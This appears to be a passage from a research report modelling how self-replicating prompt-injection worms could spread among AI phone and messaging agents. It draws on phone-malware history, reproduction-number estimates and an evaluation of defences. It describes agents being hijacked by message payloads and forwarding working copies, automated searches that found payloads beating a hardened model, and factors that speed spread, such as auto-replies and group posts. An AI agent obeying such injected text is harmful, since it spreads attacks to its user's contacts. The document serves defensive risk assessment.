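Wang, González and colleagues (2009), in *Understanding the spreading patterns of mobile phone viruses*, asked why phones hadn't yet had a major virus outbreak. They simulated a virus that spread by picture message. To approximate each person's phone book, they used a phone company's billing records to list everyone that person had been in touch with over a month. Two minutes after infection, each phone sent a copy of the virus to its whole list, and the copy infected any phone that ran the same operating system.

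The simulated outbreak was over within hours, but how many phones it reached depended on the operating system's market share. If only a few percent of people use a system, most of them have hardly any contacts who also use it. They form many small, separate groups, and a virus released in one group can't reach the others. At a share of about 9.5% of all phones, enough groups join to form one large one. The most common smartphone system had only about 3% in 2009, and Wang and colleagues think this explains why there had been no big outbreak.

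For phone agents, the equivalent of market share is the proportion of people whose agent would read the message and send on a working copy. If 20% of people have an agent connected to the same messaging app, and 40% of those agents would pass the payload on, that proportion is 8%, just below the 2009 threshold. If 30% of people had a connected agent, it would be 12%, and a large outbreak would become possible even if the agents were no easier to fool.

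These percentages are invented, and 9.5% is only a rough guide because it comes from one company's customers and counts only one-to-one contacts. A single post in a group chat can reach dozens of people, so groups would probably lower the threshold. A text payload is less tied to one kind of software than a phone virus is. Zha and Wang's worm crossed between different agent programs, so a market split among several products may give less protection than Wang and colleagues' result suggests.

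A small market share also protects less well against a virus that spreads beyond the contact list. *New generation of mobile phone viruses and corresponding countermeasures* (2010) modelled a virus that also tries numbers outside the phone book. The extra connections join otherwise separate groups, so a large outbreak can happen even when market share is below the threshold. According to *A survey of results on mobile phone datasets analysis* (2015), viruses that use contact lists do best on systems with a large market share, while those that try random numbers do better on less common ones. An assessor should therefore check whether an agent can write to numbers its user hasn't saved.

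### FluBot

Android passed the 9.5% threshold long ago, but the outbreak that followed was slower than the simulated one. FluBot spread among Android phones by text message from late 2020 until May 2022. Dawn's *International police bust FluBot phone scam* reports that Europol called it one of the fastest-spreading mobile malware programs to date. But it took months to move from country to country, probably because every victim had to install it.

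The text claimed that the recipient had a parcel on the way or a voicemail waiting, and gave a link. NCSC-FI, Finland's cyber security centre, noted that the phone was infected only if the recipient opened the link and then allowed an app to be installed. Once installed, FluBot abused Android's accessibility permission, which also gives phone agents their description of the screen, to detect when the victim opened a banking app and cover it with a fake login page.

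fedpol's *Cybercrime* (2022), a statement from the Swiss federal police, describes FluBot as texting the contacts on each infected phone. Barabosch, in *Flubot under the microscope*, gives a more detailed account based on Deutsche Telekom's monitoring. Infected phones uploaded their contact lists to a central server, which then told each phone whom to text and what to write. The text therefore usually came from a stranger. FluBot relied on people's trust in DHL or FedEx more than on their trust in friends.

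In one case that Barabosch could time, only a couple of hours passed between the theft of a contact list and the first text to a number on it. Infected phones sent about 1,000 texts a day on average, and a few sent up to 3,000. In Finland, a campaign in late November 2021 grew from tens of thousands of texts in one day to a total of millions within about a week, according to NCSC-FI's estimates and The Star's *Finland battles ‘exceptional’ malware attack spread by phones* (2021).

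Far fewer people installed the app than received a text. Early on, when FluBot was mainly in Spain, researchers got into its control server and found about 60,000 infected phones and 11 million collected phone numbers, equal to about a quarter of Spain's population, according to PRODAFT's *FluBot*. In *FluBot Malware Persists*, Tavares later counted 1.3 million internet addresses used by infected phones, but one phone can use many addresses, so there were probably far fewer phones.

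FluBot sent so many texts that it could spread even though nearly everyone ignored them. If an infected phone sends 1,000 texts a day for a week before its owner cleans it up, only one text in 7,000 has to succeed for the phone to infect another. A worm that persuaded agents more easily could spread with far fewer messages. For example, if one contact in fifty had a suitable agent and half of those agents passed the payload on, about a hundred messages would be enough.

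In January 2022, FluBot's developers added a feature that automatically answered incoming notifications with a text from the server. Segura and Govers (2022), in *Flubot*, found that the next version no longer had the feature. Unlike the mass texts, these replies would have gone to people who had just written to the victim and were expecting an answer. An auto-reply agent could pass on a payload in the same way if it carried text from one chat into another.

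Several measures reduced FluBot's spread before police shut it down. Deutsche Telekom told infected customers and helped them remove the malware. In Finland, phone companies and the authorities filtered the texts, which stopped new infections for a time even though FluBot's servers were still running, according to NCSC-FI. The Record's *FluBot Malware Gang Arrested in Barcelona* reported that police made arrests in the city while most of the stolen numbers were still Spanish. New versions appeared afterward, and FluBot spread to more countries. The outbreak ended when Dutch police took over the servers in an operation involving eleven countries.

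If each copy of a message worm contains all the instructions the next phone agent needs, the worm can keep spreading after the attacker has gone, and there might be no server for the police to seize.

### SORVEPOTEL

A worm that spread through WhatsApp in Brazil relied more directly on people's trust in their friends. It began on 29 September 2025, according to Sophos' *WhatsApp Worm Targets Brazilian Banking Customers*, and installed software that steals bank and cryptocurrency logins. TrendAI's *Self-Propagating Malware Spreading Via WhatsApp, Targets Brazilian Users* (2025) named it SORVEPOTEL.

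SORVEPOTEL ran on Windows computers. Many people stay logged in to WhatsApp in a browser through WhatsApp Web. When the worm found such a session, it sent a compressed file to all of the person's contacts and groups. Recipients saw a message in Portuguese from a friend or colleague, with a file that looked like a receipt or a budget. To become infected, they had to download the file on a computer, unpack it and open a shortcut inside, so reading the message on a phone could not infect them.

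By early October TrendAI had detected 477 cases, 457 of them in Brazil. The total was probably higher, since these are only the cases one security company saw. TrendAI does not report how many messages were sent or what share of recipients opened the file.

WhatsApp often banned infected accounts for sending too much spam. These bans depend on how an account behaves, so they could also stop a hijacked agent whose messages look innocent. But they come only after some copies have gone out, and they didn't end the campaign in Brazil. The same company, writing as Trend Micro, later found new versions of the spreading program, which the attackers may have used AI to rewrite.

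### WeWorm

Calif's *WeWorm* (2026) describes a worm that needed no action from the recipient. Calif, a security company in Palo Alto, used AI to find a flaw in the software that handles WeChat calls and to build a worm that exploits it. The company published a demonstration on 8 September 2026.

In the demonstration, the attacker's Android phone called an iPhone and took over its WeChat account while the iPhone was still ringing. The iPhone then called another Android phone and took over that account the same way. Only the second call counts as a hop, since a person started the first.

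Each takeover took a few seconds and worked whether or not anyone answered. Declining the call stopped the attempt, but the attacker could call again later, perhaps at night. The caller also had to be on the recipient's friend list. That requirement would block most strangers but hardly hinder a worm, because a worm calls each new victim from a friend's account.

Calif writes that an attacker could compromise more than a billion phones or accounts this way. That figure reflects WeChat's number of users, since the test covered only three phones. *WeChat Worm Can Hijack Accounts Without Victims Answering Calls* (Paganini, 2026) reports no evidence of real attacks.

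Calif told Tencent, which owns WeChat, about the flaw on 24 July. Tencent released updated apps on 21 August, and a week later Calif confirmed that a change on Tencent's servers had blocked the attack for all users. Tencent says it has fixed the flaw, but Calif would not say whether the flaw is gone or only the attack is blocked, according to The Next Web's *Researchers used AI to build a WeChat worm*. The delay did no known harm because Calif had kept the worm to itself, but a worm that needed only seconds per phone could have spread far in those five weeks.

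### What an agent would change

Most of these worms had to wait for a person to do something. An agent with enough access might do it instead.

| Worm | What the recipient had to do | Could an agent do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Most instant-messaging worms | Accept a file or open a link on a computer | Yes, if it operates that computer |
| FluBot | Open a link, download an app and allow its installation | Only if it can install apps and change the phone's security settings |
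| SORVEPOTEL | Download a file to a Windows computer, unpack it and open a shortcut | Yes, if it can use both WhatsApp and the computer's files |
| WeWorm | Nothing | There is nothing for it to do |

Unlike FluBot and SORVEPOTEL, a self-replicating prompt can spread without anyone opening a file or installing an app. If the product requires the user to approve each outgoing message, a person still has to act, but that person is the sender rather than the recipient. FluBot's victims had to install an unfamiliar app, whereas the sender may be approving a routine request for the tenth time that day.

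Coming from a known sender helped the instant-messaging worms, SORVEPOTEL, and WeWorm spread. People were more willing to open something from a friend, which helped the instant-messaging worms and SORVEPOTEL. WeWorm benefited because WeChat automatically treated calls from friends differently. An agent might be affected in both ways, since messages from contacts are more likely to appear in the chats it reads, and the agent may also give them more weight, though this is untested.

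An agent is harder to fix than WeChat. Tencent stopped Calif's attack for everyone by changing its servers, even for people who hadn't updated the app. A company that runs a model can also block a payload on its servers, but a reworded payload may still get through, and the block doesn't protect agents that use another company's model. Microsoft's patch and a model upgrade both failed to stop the Copilot for Word worm.

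The same variation makes a prompt less reliable for the attacker. Calif's attack worked on both Android phones and iPhones, whereas the payloads that spread among GPT-5.4 agents in the mind-virus experiments failed against Claude Sonnet 4.6. If a worm reached many agents like that, most of its copies would fail, even without a patch.

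## Estimating how far and how fast it would spread

How far a payload spreads depends mainly on the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of other agents that one hijacked agent gets to send working copies. The chain dies out if R is below 1, because each round of hijackings is on average smaller than the last, but if R is above 1 it can grow until it starts to run out of new agents. No one has measured R directly for phone agents, but an assessor can estimate it by multiplying five quantities.

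### The formula

R = n × a × v × h × c

- n is the number of people to whom a hijacked agent sends the payload.
- a is the share of those people whose messages go to an agent that can also send messages.
- v is the chance that such an agent reads this particular message.
- h is the chance that the payload hijacks an agent that has read it.
- c is the chance that the newly hijacked agent sends out a complete, working copy.

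Each factor applies only to the agents that remain after the previous one. The hypothetical three-agent test in the section on testing shows how to calculate the last three factors. For the second agents, v is 24/30, h is 12/24 and c is 8/12, so their product is 8/30, or about 0.27.

A hijack rate calculated over all test runs usually includes runs in which the agent never saw the text, so multiplying it by v would count those failures twice. It is also better to estimate h and c from the second and third agents in a chain than from the first, because only the later agents read copies written by another agent.

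### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are assumptions. A hijacked agent writes to 150 people. An agent that could pass the message on has a 50% chance of reading it, a 10% chance of following its instructions if it reads them, and a 50% chance of sending a complete copy if it follows them. The columns differ only in how many of those 150 people have such an agent.

| | 2% of contacts have a suitable agent | 30% of contacts have one |
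|---|---|---|
| People who receive the payload | 150 | 150 |
| Those with a suitable agent | 3 | 45 |
| Agents that read it | 1.5 | 22.5 |
| Agents that follow it | 0.15 | 2.25 |
| Agents that send a complete copy (R) | 0.075 | 1.125 |

The chain dies out almost at once at a share of 2% but can grow at 30%, although the agents are no easier to fool. The threshold, where R equals 1, is a share of 1 ÷ (150 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5), or about 27%.

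An R below 1 limits the spread but doesn't prevent it. On average, each agent hijacked by the attacker's own messages leads to a total of 1 ÷ (1 − R) hijacked agents, including itself. If those messages hijack 1,000 agents, an R of 0.075 would add about 80 more, while an R of 0.9 would add 9,000. An attacker who can send first messages in bulk, as FluBot's operators did, could therefore do a lot of damage even with an R below 1.

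An R above 1 does not guarantee an outbreak either, because the first few agents may happen not to reach any others that can pass the payload on. Miller (2008), in *Spread of infectious disease through clustered populations*, notes that if every contact has the same chance of passing an infection on, the chance that one case starts an epidemic equals the share of the population that the epidemic reaches. With randomly arranged contacts and an R of 1.125, both are about 21%. A payload that starts with one agent would therefore die out early about four times in five, and otherwise reach roughly a fifth of the agents that can read and send messages.

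Small errors matter a lot close to the threshold. Lowering any one factor by a little over 11% brings R from 1.125 to below 1. The assumed h of 10% is lower than most hijack rates in the Android studies, and doubling it to 20% would halve the threshold share to about 13%. None of those studies measured c.

### Finding n and a

The value of n depends on how the agent sends the payload. The last column of this table uses the same rates as the example, including the assumed 30% share.

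| Way of sending | What n counts | Example of n | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to the sender | Nobody new, in a one-to-one chat | 0 | 0 |
| Replies to others who write later | Different people who write while the payload is still in the agent's context or memory | 20 (assumed) | 0.15 |
| New messages to contacts | People the agent manages to message | 97 (average number of chats in a 2018 study) | 0.73 |
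| Post in a group | Members who haven't already received it | 142 (average public WhatsApp group in 2018, minus the sender) | 1.07 |

The 97 comes from *A Study of WhatsApp Usage Patterns and Prediction Models without Message Content* (2018), which logged 10,730 conversations belonging to 111 users, or about 97 each. Some were group chats, so an agent could reach more than 97 people, but an agent that wrote once in each two-person chat would reach fewer. If 97 is closer to the truth than the assumed 150, a 30% share is not enough to sustain the worm.

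The group figure comes from *WhatsApp, Doc?* (2018), which covers public groups that strangers can join. These had 143 members on average, and the largest had 314. Private groups are usually much smaller. In a survey described in *Uncritical polarized groups* (2019), most of the respondents' WhatsApp groups had between three and 30 members, and larger groups were progressively rarer. A post in a group of ten reaches at most nine others, which adds only 0.07 to R in the example. An agent would have to post in about 15 such groups, with no members in common, to bring R to 1.

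The other rates may also differ in groups. In the public groups, 75% of users sent fewer than five messages over six months, so an agent that reads a chat only when its user wants to reply would rarely open these groups. But a user who doesn't keep up with a busy group has an obvious reason to ask an agent to summarise it.

Those counts of n are eight years old, but an assessor can replace them by counting the chats on a sample of real accounts. The agent may reach fewer than n chats if it gives up after a certain number of steps, or if it uses the app's forward function and runs into WhatsApp's forwarding limits.

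Estimating a is harder. Zhang and colleagues cite 40,000 active OpenClaw agents, the project's own count in April 2026. On a messaging service with a billion users, that would be one user in 25,000. If the owners were scattered at random, an infected agent that wrote to 150 people would have less than a 1% chance of reaching another OpenClaw agent. But owners are clustered, since people who run such agents often know one another and put their agents in the same groups. The count also leaves out phone agents.

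A national average can therefore be badly wrong for a particular community. Suppose a company gives all its staff the same phone agent, so that a is 1 for messages between colleagues. With the other assumed rates unchanged, R exceeds 1 when each agent writes to more than 40 colleagues. The worm could then reach most of the staff, even if it never spread far outside the company.

### What the average hides

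#### People with many contacts

Someone with many contacts is more likely to receive the payload, because more people can send it to them, and their agent can then pass it to more people. The relevant number is therefore the mean excess degree, which is the average number of contacts, not counting the sender, that a person has when a message reaches them.

Newman, in *The spread of epidemic disease on networks*, derives the epidemic threshold from this quantity. Miller gives the matching formula for the reproduction number:

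R = T × ⟨k² − k⟩ ÷ ⟨k⟩

Here k is a person's number of contacts, the angle brackets mean an average over everyone, and T is the chance that the infection passes from one person to a given contact. For a message worm, T is a × v × h × c, which is 0.0075 in the example with a 30% share.

Suppose half of the people have 50 contacts and the other half have 250. The average is still 150, but a message is five times as likely to reach someone from the well-connected half, so the mean excess degree is about 216. That raises R from 1.125 to 1.62 and lowers the threshold share from 27% to 19%. An assessor who used the plain average would wrongly consider a share of 20% safe.

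The effect would be stronger if well-connected people were also more likely to use an agent. It would mostly disappear if each agent stopped after 20 messages, because a long contact list would then make little difference.

#### Overlapping contacts

Friends tend to know the same people. If a third of Jonas's 150 contacts are also Maya's, 50 of the copies his agent sends go to people who already have one from her.

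The effect of this overlap depends on whether an agent responds the same way each time. If each copy has a separate chance of hijacking the agent, the overlap hardly matters in the example, because Maya's message will have hijacked fewer than one of the 50 people's agents on average. If an agent always responds as it did to the first copy, the 50 repeat copies hijack no new agents, and R falls from 1.125 to 0.75. A tester can find out which is closer to the truth by sending the same agent a second copy from a different contact.

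Overlap between people's contacts also matters more for a payload that usually works. *Mechanics of Pandemics* (2026) explains that someone who sees the same family and colleagues every day can infect only so many people, and that this limits a disease's spread more when the disease is more transmissible. Occasional contacts carry the disease from one cluster to another. In messaging, these might be a plumber, someone selling a bicycle or the other parents at a new school. A very effective payload could spread through a family's agents in an evening and then depend on a few chats like these to go further.

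Miller tested his calculations on a simulated Portland, Oregon, with 1.6 million people. Clustering mainly slowed an epidemic's growth and had little effect on its likelihood or final size unless people had few contacts or the clustering was very strong. *Properties of highly clustered networks* reports a larger effect on size, and also finds that clustering can lower the epidemic threshold because the disease has several routes to the same person. Miller attributes results like these to networks in which people have few contacts and well-connected people mostly link to one another.

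Both cases could apply to phone agents at different times. If 2% of people have a suitable agent, someone with 150 contacts has only about three who do, and clustering could greatly reduce a worm's reach. At 30%, the same person has about 45 such contacts, and clustering would probably slow the worm more than it would limit its reach.

#### Many users with the same model

An average h of 10% could mean that a payload has a 10% chance of hijacking each agent. If four models are equally common, it could also mean that the payload hijacks 40% of the agents running one model and none of those running the other three.

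R is 1.125 in both cases if users of the different models mix at random. But the second payload can never reach the three-quarters of agents that use other models. By the simple calculation that gave 21% above, it would reach 21% of the agents on the vulnerable model, or about 5% of all agents. This fits Miller's finding that differences in susceptibility have their greatest effect on an epidemic's size.

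The average is misleading if users of the vulnerable model mostly message one another, as could happen if they share an employer, a family plan or a popular phone brand. Among these users, h is 40% and R is 4.5.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) reports that 12 of 15 academic designs for financial trading agents ran on the GPT-4 family, so one weakness could affect all 12. It also cites research that found correlated errors across more than 350 language models, which suggests that even agents on different models may fail on the same text. An assessor should therefore calculate R separately for each common model, and again after each major update, because an update can suddenly change h for all of a model's users.

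### R in a simulation of shared documents

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measures R for assistants that read and write documents for their users. An infected assistant saves the payload in its memory and adds it to documents it writes later. A colleague's assistant that reads one of these documents may save the payload too. The assistants never message each other. In the main experiments, the assistants sent their documents through an attacker's web service, which restored a clean copy of the payload each time.

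To measure spread, the researchers ran four models in three simulated communities of 30 people, each starting with three poisoned documents. They traced most infections to the last document the assistant had read from an infected source, then counted how many of those each assistant had caused.

| Model | R for assistants infected in steps 0–15 | R for assistants infected in steps 16–30 |
|---|---|---|
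| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.32 | 0.94 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.12 | 0.41 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.57 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.59 | 0.68 |

R fell below 1 in the second period because fewer uninfected assistants were left. By the end, the payload had reached 60–80% of the Luna assistants and at least 77% of the others in every run.

The early figures come from only 19 to 30 infections per model. One Kimi assistant infected 19 others, and without it Kimi's early R would be about 1.4. The figures also aren't reliable estimates of R on phones, because everyone in the simulation had an assistant and everyone in a community used the same model.

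In the study's smaller simulations, an assistant that read an infected document adopted the payload in 69% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. But only 18% to 55% of the documents that uninfected assistants read were infected. The equivalent of h was therefore high, and the spread depended more on how often assistants encountered the payload. On phones, too, the spread is likely to depend more on exposure than on h while few contacts have suitable agents.

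The spread was also very uneven. In the communities of 30, 53% of the infected assistants infected nobody, while the top 20% caused 69% of the traced infections. The three assistants that infected the most others were each the most widely read in their run. At the same average R, uneven spread makes a single infected agent less likely to start an outbreak. If message worms spread as unevenly as the payload did among the Kimi assistants, the chance that one agent starts a large outbreak at an R of 1.125 would fall from 21% to about 6%. But an attacker who started with the most popular accounts would have a much better chance.

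One document infected 14 assistants directly over 41 steps. A message pinned in a busy group could work the same way, so an estimate of n should include people who join or catch up later.

### Doubling time

How quickly the worm spreads depends on both R and the generation time, which is the average time between one agent sending the payload and the next agent sending it on.

After g generations, one hijacked agent has led to a generation of R^g new ones on average. Setting R^g equal to 2 and solving for g gives the number of generations needed to double:

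doubling time = generation time × ln 2 ÷ ln R

With an R of 1.125, doubling takes 5.9 generations. That is 35 hours if each generation takes six hours, or 12 minutes if each takes two minutes.

| R | Generations to double | Six hours per generation | Two minutes per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 14.2 | 85 hours | 28 minutes |
| 1.125 | 5.9 | 35 hours | 12 minutes |
| 1.25 | 3.1 | 19 hours | 6 minutes |
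| 2 | 1 | 6 hours | 2 minutes |

Increasing any one factor by 11% raises R from 1.125 to 1.25 and cuts the doubling time almost in half. An assessor who knows each factor only roughly can therefore give, at best, a wide range for how fast the injection would spread.

At an R of 1.125, an outbreak that starts with one agent takes 78 generations to reach 10,000 newly infected agents per generation. If each generation takes six hours, that is nearly three weeks, which leaves time for people to notice and for companies to respond. If each takes two minutes, it is 2.6 hours, so the outbreak could happen while the people who would have to stop it are asleep.

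#### What sets the generation time

Most of the generation time is likely to be spent waiting for an agent to read the message. If a user has the agent check the chats every 12 hours, a new message waits six hours on average. A notification that wakes the agent can reduce the wait to seconds.

Sending can also take time. If a phone agent needs 20 seconds to find each contact, type the message and send it, writing to 150 people takes 50 minutes, and the average copy is sent after 25 minutes. Even if every recipient's agent responds within two minutes, the generation time is about 27 minutes and the number of hijacked agents doubles every 2.6 hours. The 12-minute figure applies only to agents that can send all their copies almost at once, such as by posting in a large group or calling an app function.

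The average generation time can also hide a fast group of agents. Suppose R is 3, half of the agents respond in two minutes and the other half take 12 hours. The average is about six hours, which gives a doubling time of 3.8 hours. But each hijacked agent hijacks an average of 1.5 fast agents, so the number of hijacked fast agents doubles every 3.4 minutes. The slow agents will receive the payload long before most of their users ask for a summary.

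Doubling also describes only the early part of an outbreak. In the *Share-Borne AI Virus* communities, the number of infected assistants grew roughly linearly, by about one every two steps for most models. There were only 30 people to reach, and the schedule of tasks determined how often they exchanged documents. The median time between an assistant's infection and one it caused was about ten steps, also mostly because of that schedule.

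#### Auto-replies

A standing rule to answer messages automatically can make a worm spread much faster without reaching more agents. Suppose the agents in the example can write to any contact, and their users turn on a rule that makes them read each message as it arrives. If the rule covers only messages the agents would have read later anyway, v stays at 50% and R stays at 1.125, but the generation time could fall from six hours to two minutes if sending is fast. With an R of 0.075, the same rule would only make the chain end sooner.

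The rule raises R if it makes agents read messages they would otherwise never open. If v rose from 50% to 100%, R would double to 2.25. An assessor should check separately whether the rule does this, since a company could advertise it simply as a way to answer friends faster.

If the agents can only reply in the one-to-one chat they are reading, R is zero no matter how many copies they send each other, so the number of copies is a poor measure of how far a worm has spread.

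### AgentWorm's projection

Zhang and colleagues projected how AgentWorm would spread among OpenClaw agents. They multiplied the worm's success rate in their trials by the number of other agents that an infected agent meets in each cycle of interaction, which they assumed to be five. This gave a reproduction number of 4.2 for MiniMax M2.5 (84% success rate) and 2.0 for Kimi-K2.5 (40%).

In an earlier version of the study, infected agents never recovered, and the worm eventually reached all 40,000 agents. With MiniMax, this took "roughly 5 interaction cycles". That seems too fast if the outbreak starts with one agent. Each infected agent infects 4.2 others per cycle, so the total grows at most 5.2-fold per cycle and reaches only about 3,800 after five. Infecting nearly all 40,000 would take seven or eight cycles.

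The current version lets some agents recover and become vulnerable again. If owners clean 5% of infected agents in each cycle, infection settles at 95–97% of the population. If they clean half, it settles at 37–58%. The worm dies out only when owners clean half of the infected agents in each cycle and each agent meets just one other.

This result depends heavily on the assumption of five agents per cycle. That figure corresponds to n × a × v in the formula above, the number of agents that read a copy. In the worked example, this number is 1.5 with a 2% share and 22.5 with a 30% share. At 1.5, even AgentWorm's overall success rate of 63% gives an R of only 0.95, if each agent sends the payload once.

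Zhang and colleagues' reproduction number also counts only the infections in one cycle, whereas R counts all the infections an agent causes. In the earlier version, a value of 0.645 still infected every agent, because infected agents stayed infected and kept meeting others, so 1 is not the threshold in that model. For the same reason, the figures could understate how many agents each infected one eventually reaches. But the model also assumes that agents keep meeting new ones, and a real group chat probably has the same five agents from one day to the next.

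Each target could be attacked up to three times. The first attempt succeeded 62% of the time for MiniMax and 22% for Kimi, and using those rates would reduce their reproduction numbers to 3.1 and 1.1. However, 55% of the Kimi agents passed the payload on, whether or not they ran the harmful command, and using that rate would raise Kimi's reproduction number from 2.0 to 2.75.

With a success rate of 63%, R exceeds 1 if an infected agent meets more than about 1.6 new agents before its owner cleans it. That is easy to imagine where agents share several groups, so Zhang and colleagues are probably right that AgentWorm could sustain itself in some places. Their estimates of how fast it would spread, and how much of the population it would infect, depend too heavily on assumptions about contact between agents to be useful forecasts. The search for self-spreading posts on Moltbook, where large numbers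 of agents met, found no lasting spread.

### How many clean tests show that R is below 1

A tester who never sees an agent pass the payload on may want to conclude that R is below 1. This is true only if h × c is less than 1 ÷ (n × a × v). In the example with a 30% share, 22.5 agents read the copies from each hijacked agent, so h × c must be below 1/22.5, or about 0.044.

A few failed attempts can't establish that. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no success in N independent runs is (1 − p)^N, which falls to 5% when N is about 3/p. So after N runs without a success, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/N, a result known as the rule of three. To show that h × c is below 0.044, the tester needs about 68 runs without a success.

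The number of runs is simply three times the number of agents that would read the copies, rounded up:

| Situation | Agents that read the copies | Runs needed without a success |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of contacts have a suitable agent | 1.5 | 5 |
| 30% have one | 22.5 | 68 |
| 30% have one, and half of the people have 250 contacts while the rest have 50 | 32.4 | 98 |
| All 150 contacts have one | 75 | 225 |

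A test that was long enough when a product launched may therefore be too short once the product is popular, even if the product hasn't changed.

To support the same claim in the second situation, the tester needs about 107 runs in total if one succeeds and about 142 if two succeed. Zhang and colleagues had a similar problem with small numbers. They found no sandbox in any of the 36 personal OpenClaw set-ups they examined, but their 95% confidence interval reached 9.7%, so nearly one owner in ten could have been using a sandbox.

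Only runs in which the agent read the whole payload count towards the total, because v is already in the formula. The runs must also be independent. A run is a success if the agent sent a complete copy to anyone, including an account that couldn't have passed it on. The estimates of n, a and v are also uncertain, so the tester should use the highest plausible value of each.

Most importantly, the result covers only the attacks that the tester tried, so an early result can be misleading. *Share-Borne AI Virus* used an AI agent to repeatedly revise and test the payload until a version got past the first infected assistant to a second one in more than half of the runs. For GPT-OSS-120B, this took 109 runs and $1.71 in model calls. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the success rate was only about 10% after some 570 runs, then stayed near zero for roughly 1,500 more. The search met its target after 4,002 runs,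 at a cost of about $199. Someone who had tested Luna with payloads from the middle of that search could have collected 68 clean runs many times over.

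## Controls that stop the spread

A control can stop a worm without blocking every copy of the payload, as long as it brings the reproduction number, R, below 1. That means cutting the spread by a little over 11% in the worked example, where R was 1.125, and by 78% among people who all use the same vulnerable model, where R was 4.5.

Researchers have tried only a few controls against self-replicating prompts, and apparently none on phone agents. The controls below follow the payload's route, from the incoming message to the copies the agent sends.

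### Keeping the message away from the agent

A phone agent could ignore chats from people its user doesn't know. Cohen and colleagues discuss a similar rule for email, where the assistant stores only messages from listed senders, or only messages the user has written or answered. The assistant then has less background for its replies. On a phone, the user would also lose the agent's help with chats from a new plumber or landlord.

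This rule hardly changes R, because most copies after the attacker's first message come from contacts. But it reduces the number of agents the attacker can reach directly. With an R of 0.9, an attacker who hijacks 1,000 agents ends up with about 10,000. If the rule protects 900 of the first 1,000, the total falls to about 1,000.

A filter could check each message for injected instructions before the agent reads it. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says that such filters don't usually catch fully developed attacks, which resemble the tricks people play on one another. The filter has to recognise a lie, often without the necessary context. In OpenAI's example, an email that looked like a routine follow-up about a company restructuring directed the assistant to find an employee's details and submit them to an outside address. The attack worked in half of the tests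 with one particular user request.

A limit on message length might suit chat better than email. Cohen and colleagues expect it to raise many false alarms in email, where ordinary messages can be long. Most chat messages are short, so a phone agent that skipped very long ones would rarely miss anything important to its user. Cohen and colleagues also note that attackers can write shorter payloads.

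### Training the model to resist

Training a model to resist injections can lower h, the chance that a payload hijacks an agent that has read it. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes how the company trains an automated attacker, also called GPT-Red, against a group of defending models. The attacker earns a reward when an injection works, and a defender earns one when it resists the injection and still completes its task. As the defenders improve, the attacker has to find new attacks. OpenAI then used injections from the finished attacker to train GPT-5.6.

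GPT-Red found a working attack against the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of a set of scenarios it hadn't trained on, compared with 13% for human testers. It also got an AI agent running a real vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut prices and cancel another customer's order.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the model produced by this training, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. "Direct" usually means that the attacker addresses the model itself, whereas an agent reads a chat message on its user's behalf. Sol's results on indirect injection are more relevant. It resisted over 97% of attacks on several tests of indirect injection in browsing and developer tools. None of these results covers messaging apps or injections that copy themselves.

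In the worked example with a 30% share of suitable agents, R equals 11.25 × h. If h were 3%, R would be 0.34 and the worm would die out. However, one class of attack had success rates of over 95% against GPT-5.1, and OpenAI says only that its rate against Sol is below 10%. A payload that succeeded nearly 10% of the time on a phone would leave R near the original 1.125.

The figures also come from the company that sells the model, and they partly measure its resistance to the same attacker that helped train it. In the *Share-Borne AI Virus* experiments, a long automated search still found a payload that spread among assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna, a related model. Training seems to make a working payload harder to find, but not impossible.

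In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI describes imitating attacks that it observes in the wild and training its browser agent to resist them. OpenAI reports that the training didn't reduce the model's abilities or make it refuse more legitimate requests. But it doesn't protect people whose agents run on other companies' models or on older versions. Training also takes time after an attack appears, so it could help against a worm that takes weeks to spread, but hardly against one that doubles every 12 minutes. OpenAI also says that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

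OpenAI also plans to train its models against the self-copying injections that GPT-Red found in September 2026. This could fill an important gap, because a model has little other reason to refuse a payload that contains only instructions to copy it. The mind-virus experiments suggest that even a written warning about such instructions can help.

### Comparing incoming and outgoing text

Cohen and colleagues' Virtual Donkey detector looks for text that a model has copied from its input to its output.

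The detector compares a newly written email with each email the model was given as context, using three standard measures of overlap. One counts short runs of identical words, another allows for slight variations, and the third finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts. A small classifier takes the highest score on each measure and flags the new email if it looks like a worm. The user then gets a warning and decides whether to send the email. The method takes little compute because it doesn't need a second language model.

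Cohen and colleagues trained and tested the detector on 10,000 generated emails, half of them containing the worm. It caught every worm in the test portion and raised a false alarm on 1.5% of the harmless emails, or about one in 66. As Matsuoka notes, these rates apply to the reported test distribution. They are less impressive on unfamiliar material:

| Material | Worms caught at the standard setting | False alarms at that setting | False alarms at the setting that catches every worm |
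|---|---|---|---|
| Original payload, Enron emails | 100% | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| Payload that changes the writing style | 100% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Payload that adds advertising | 99.9% | 1.6% | 87.7% |
| Payload that adds a phishing link | 99.3% | 1.3% | 82.2% |
| Twenty other ways of making the model obey | 98.8% | 2.6% | 48.6% |
| Original payload, Hillary Clinton's emails | 93.6% | 12.3% | 86.4% |

On four of the five unfamiliar sets, a detector set to catch every worm is useless because it also flags about half or more of the harmless emails. But the standard setting would be enough to stop many worms. Even on the Clinton emails, it would cut R in the worked example from 1.125 to 0.07 if users never sent a flagged message.

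The faster a worm spreads, the larger the share of copies a detector must catch to stop it. The 2025 conference version of Cohen and colleagues' Morris II paper reports that each infected email assistant compromised 20 new ones within one to three days. If R were 20, a detector that caught 93.6% of copies would still leave it at about 1.3, high enough for the worm to keep spreading.

False alarms may be the bigger problem in practice. At a rate of 1.5%, an agent that writes 50 messages a day would produce about five false alarms a week. At the Clinton rate, it would produce about six a day. Real worms would be so rare that nearly every warning would be false, and users would probably learn to ignore the warnings.

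People also forward information on purpose. If Maya asks her agent to send Jonas the address that Leila gave her, the outgoing message should match the incoming one. The software could allow copying that the user requested, as long as it checks the user's own words rather than the model's description of them.

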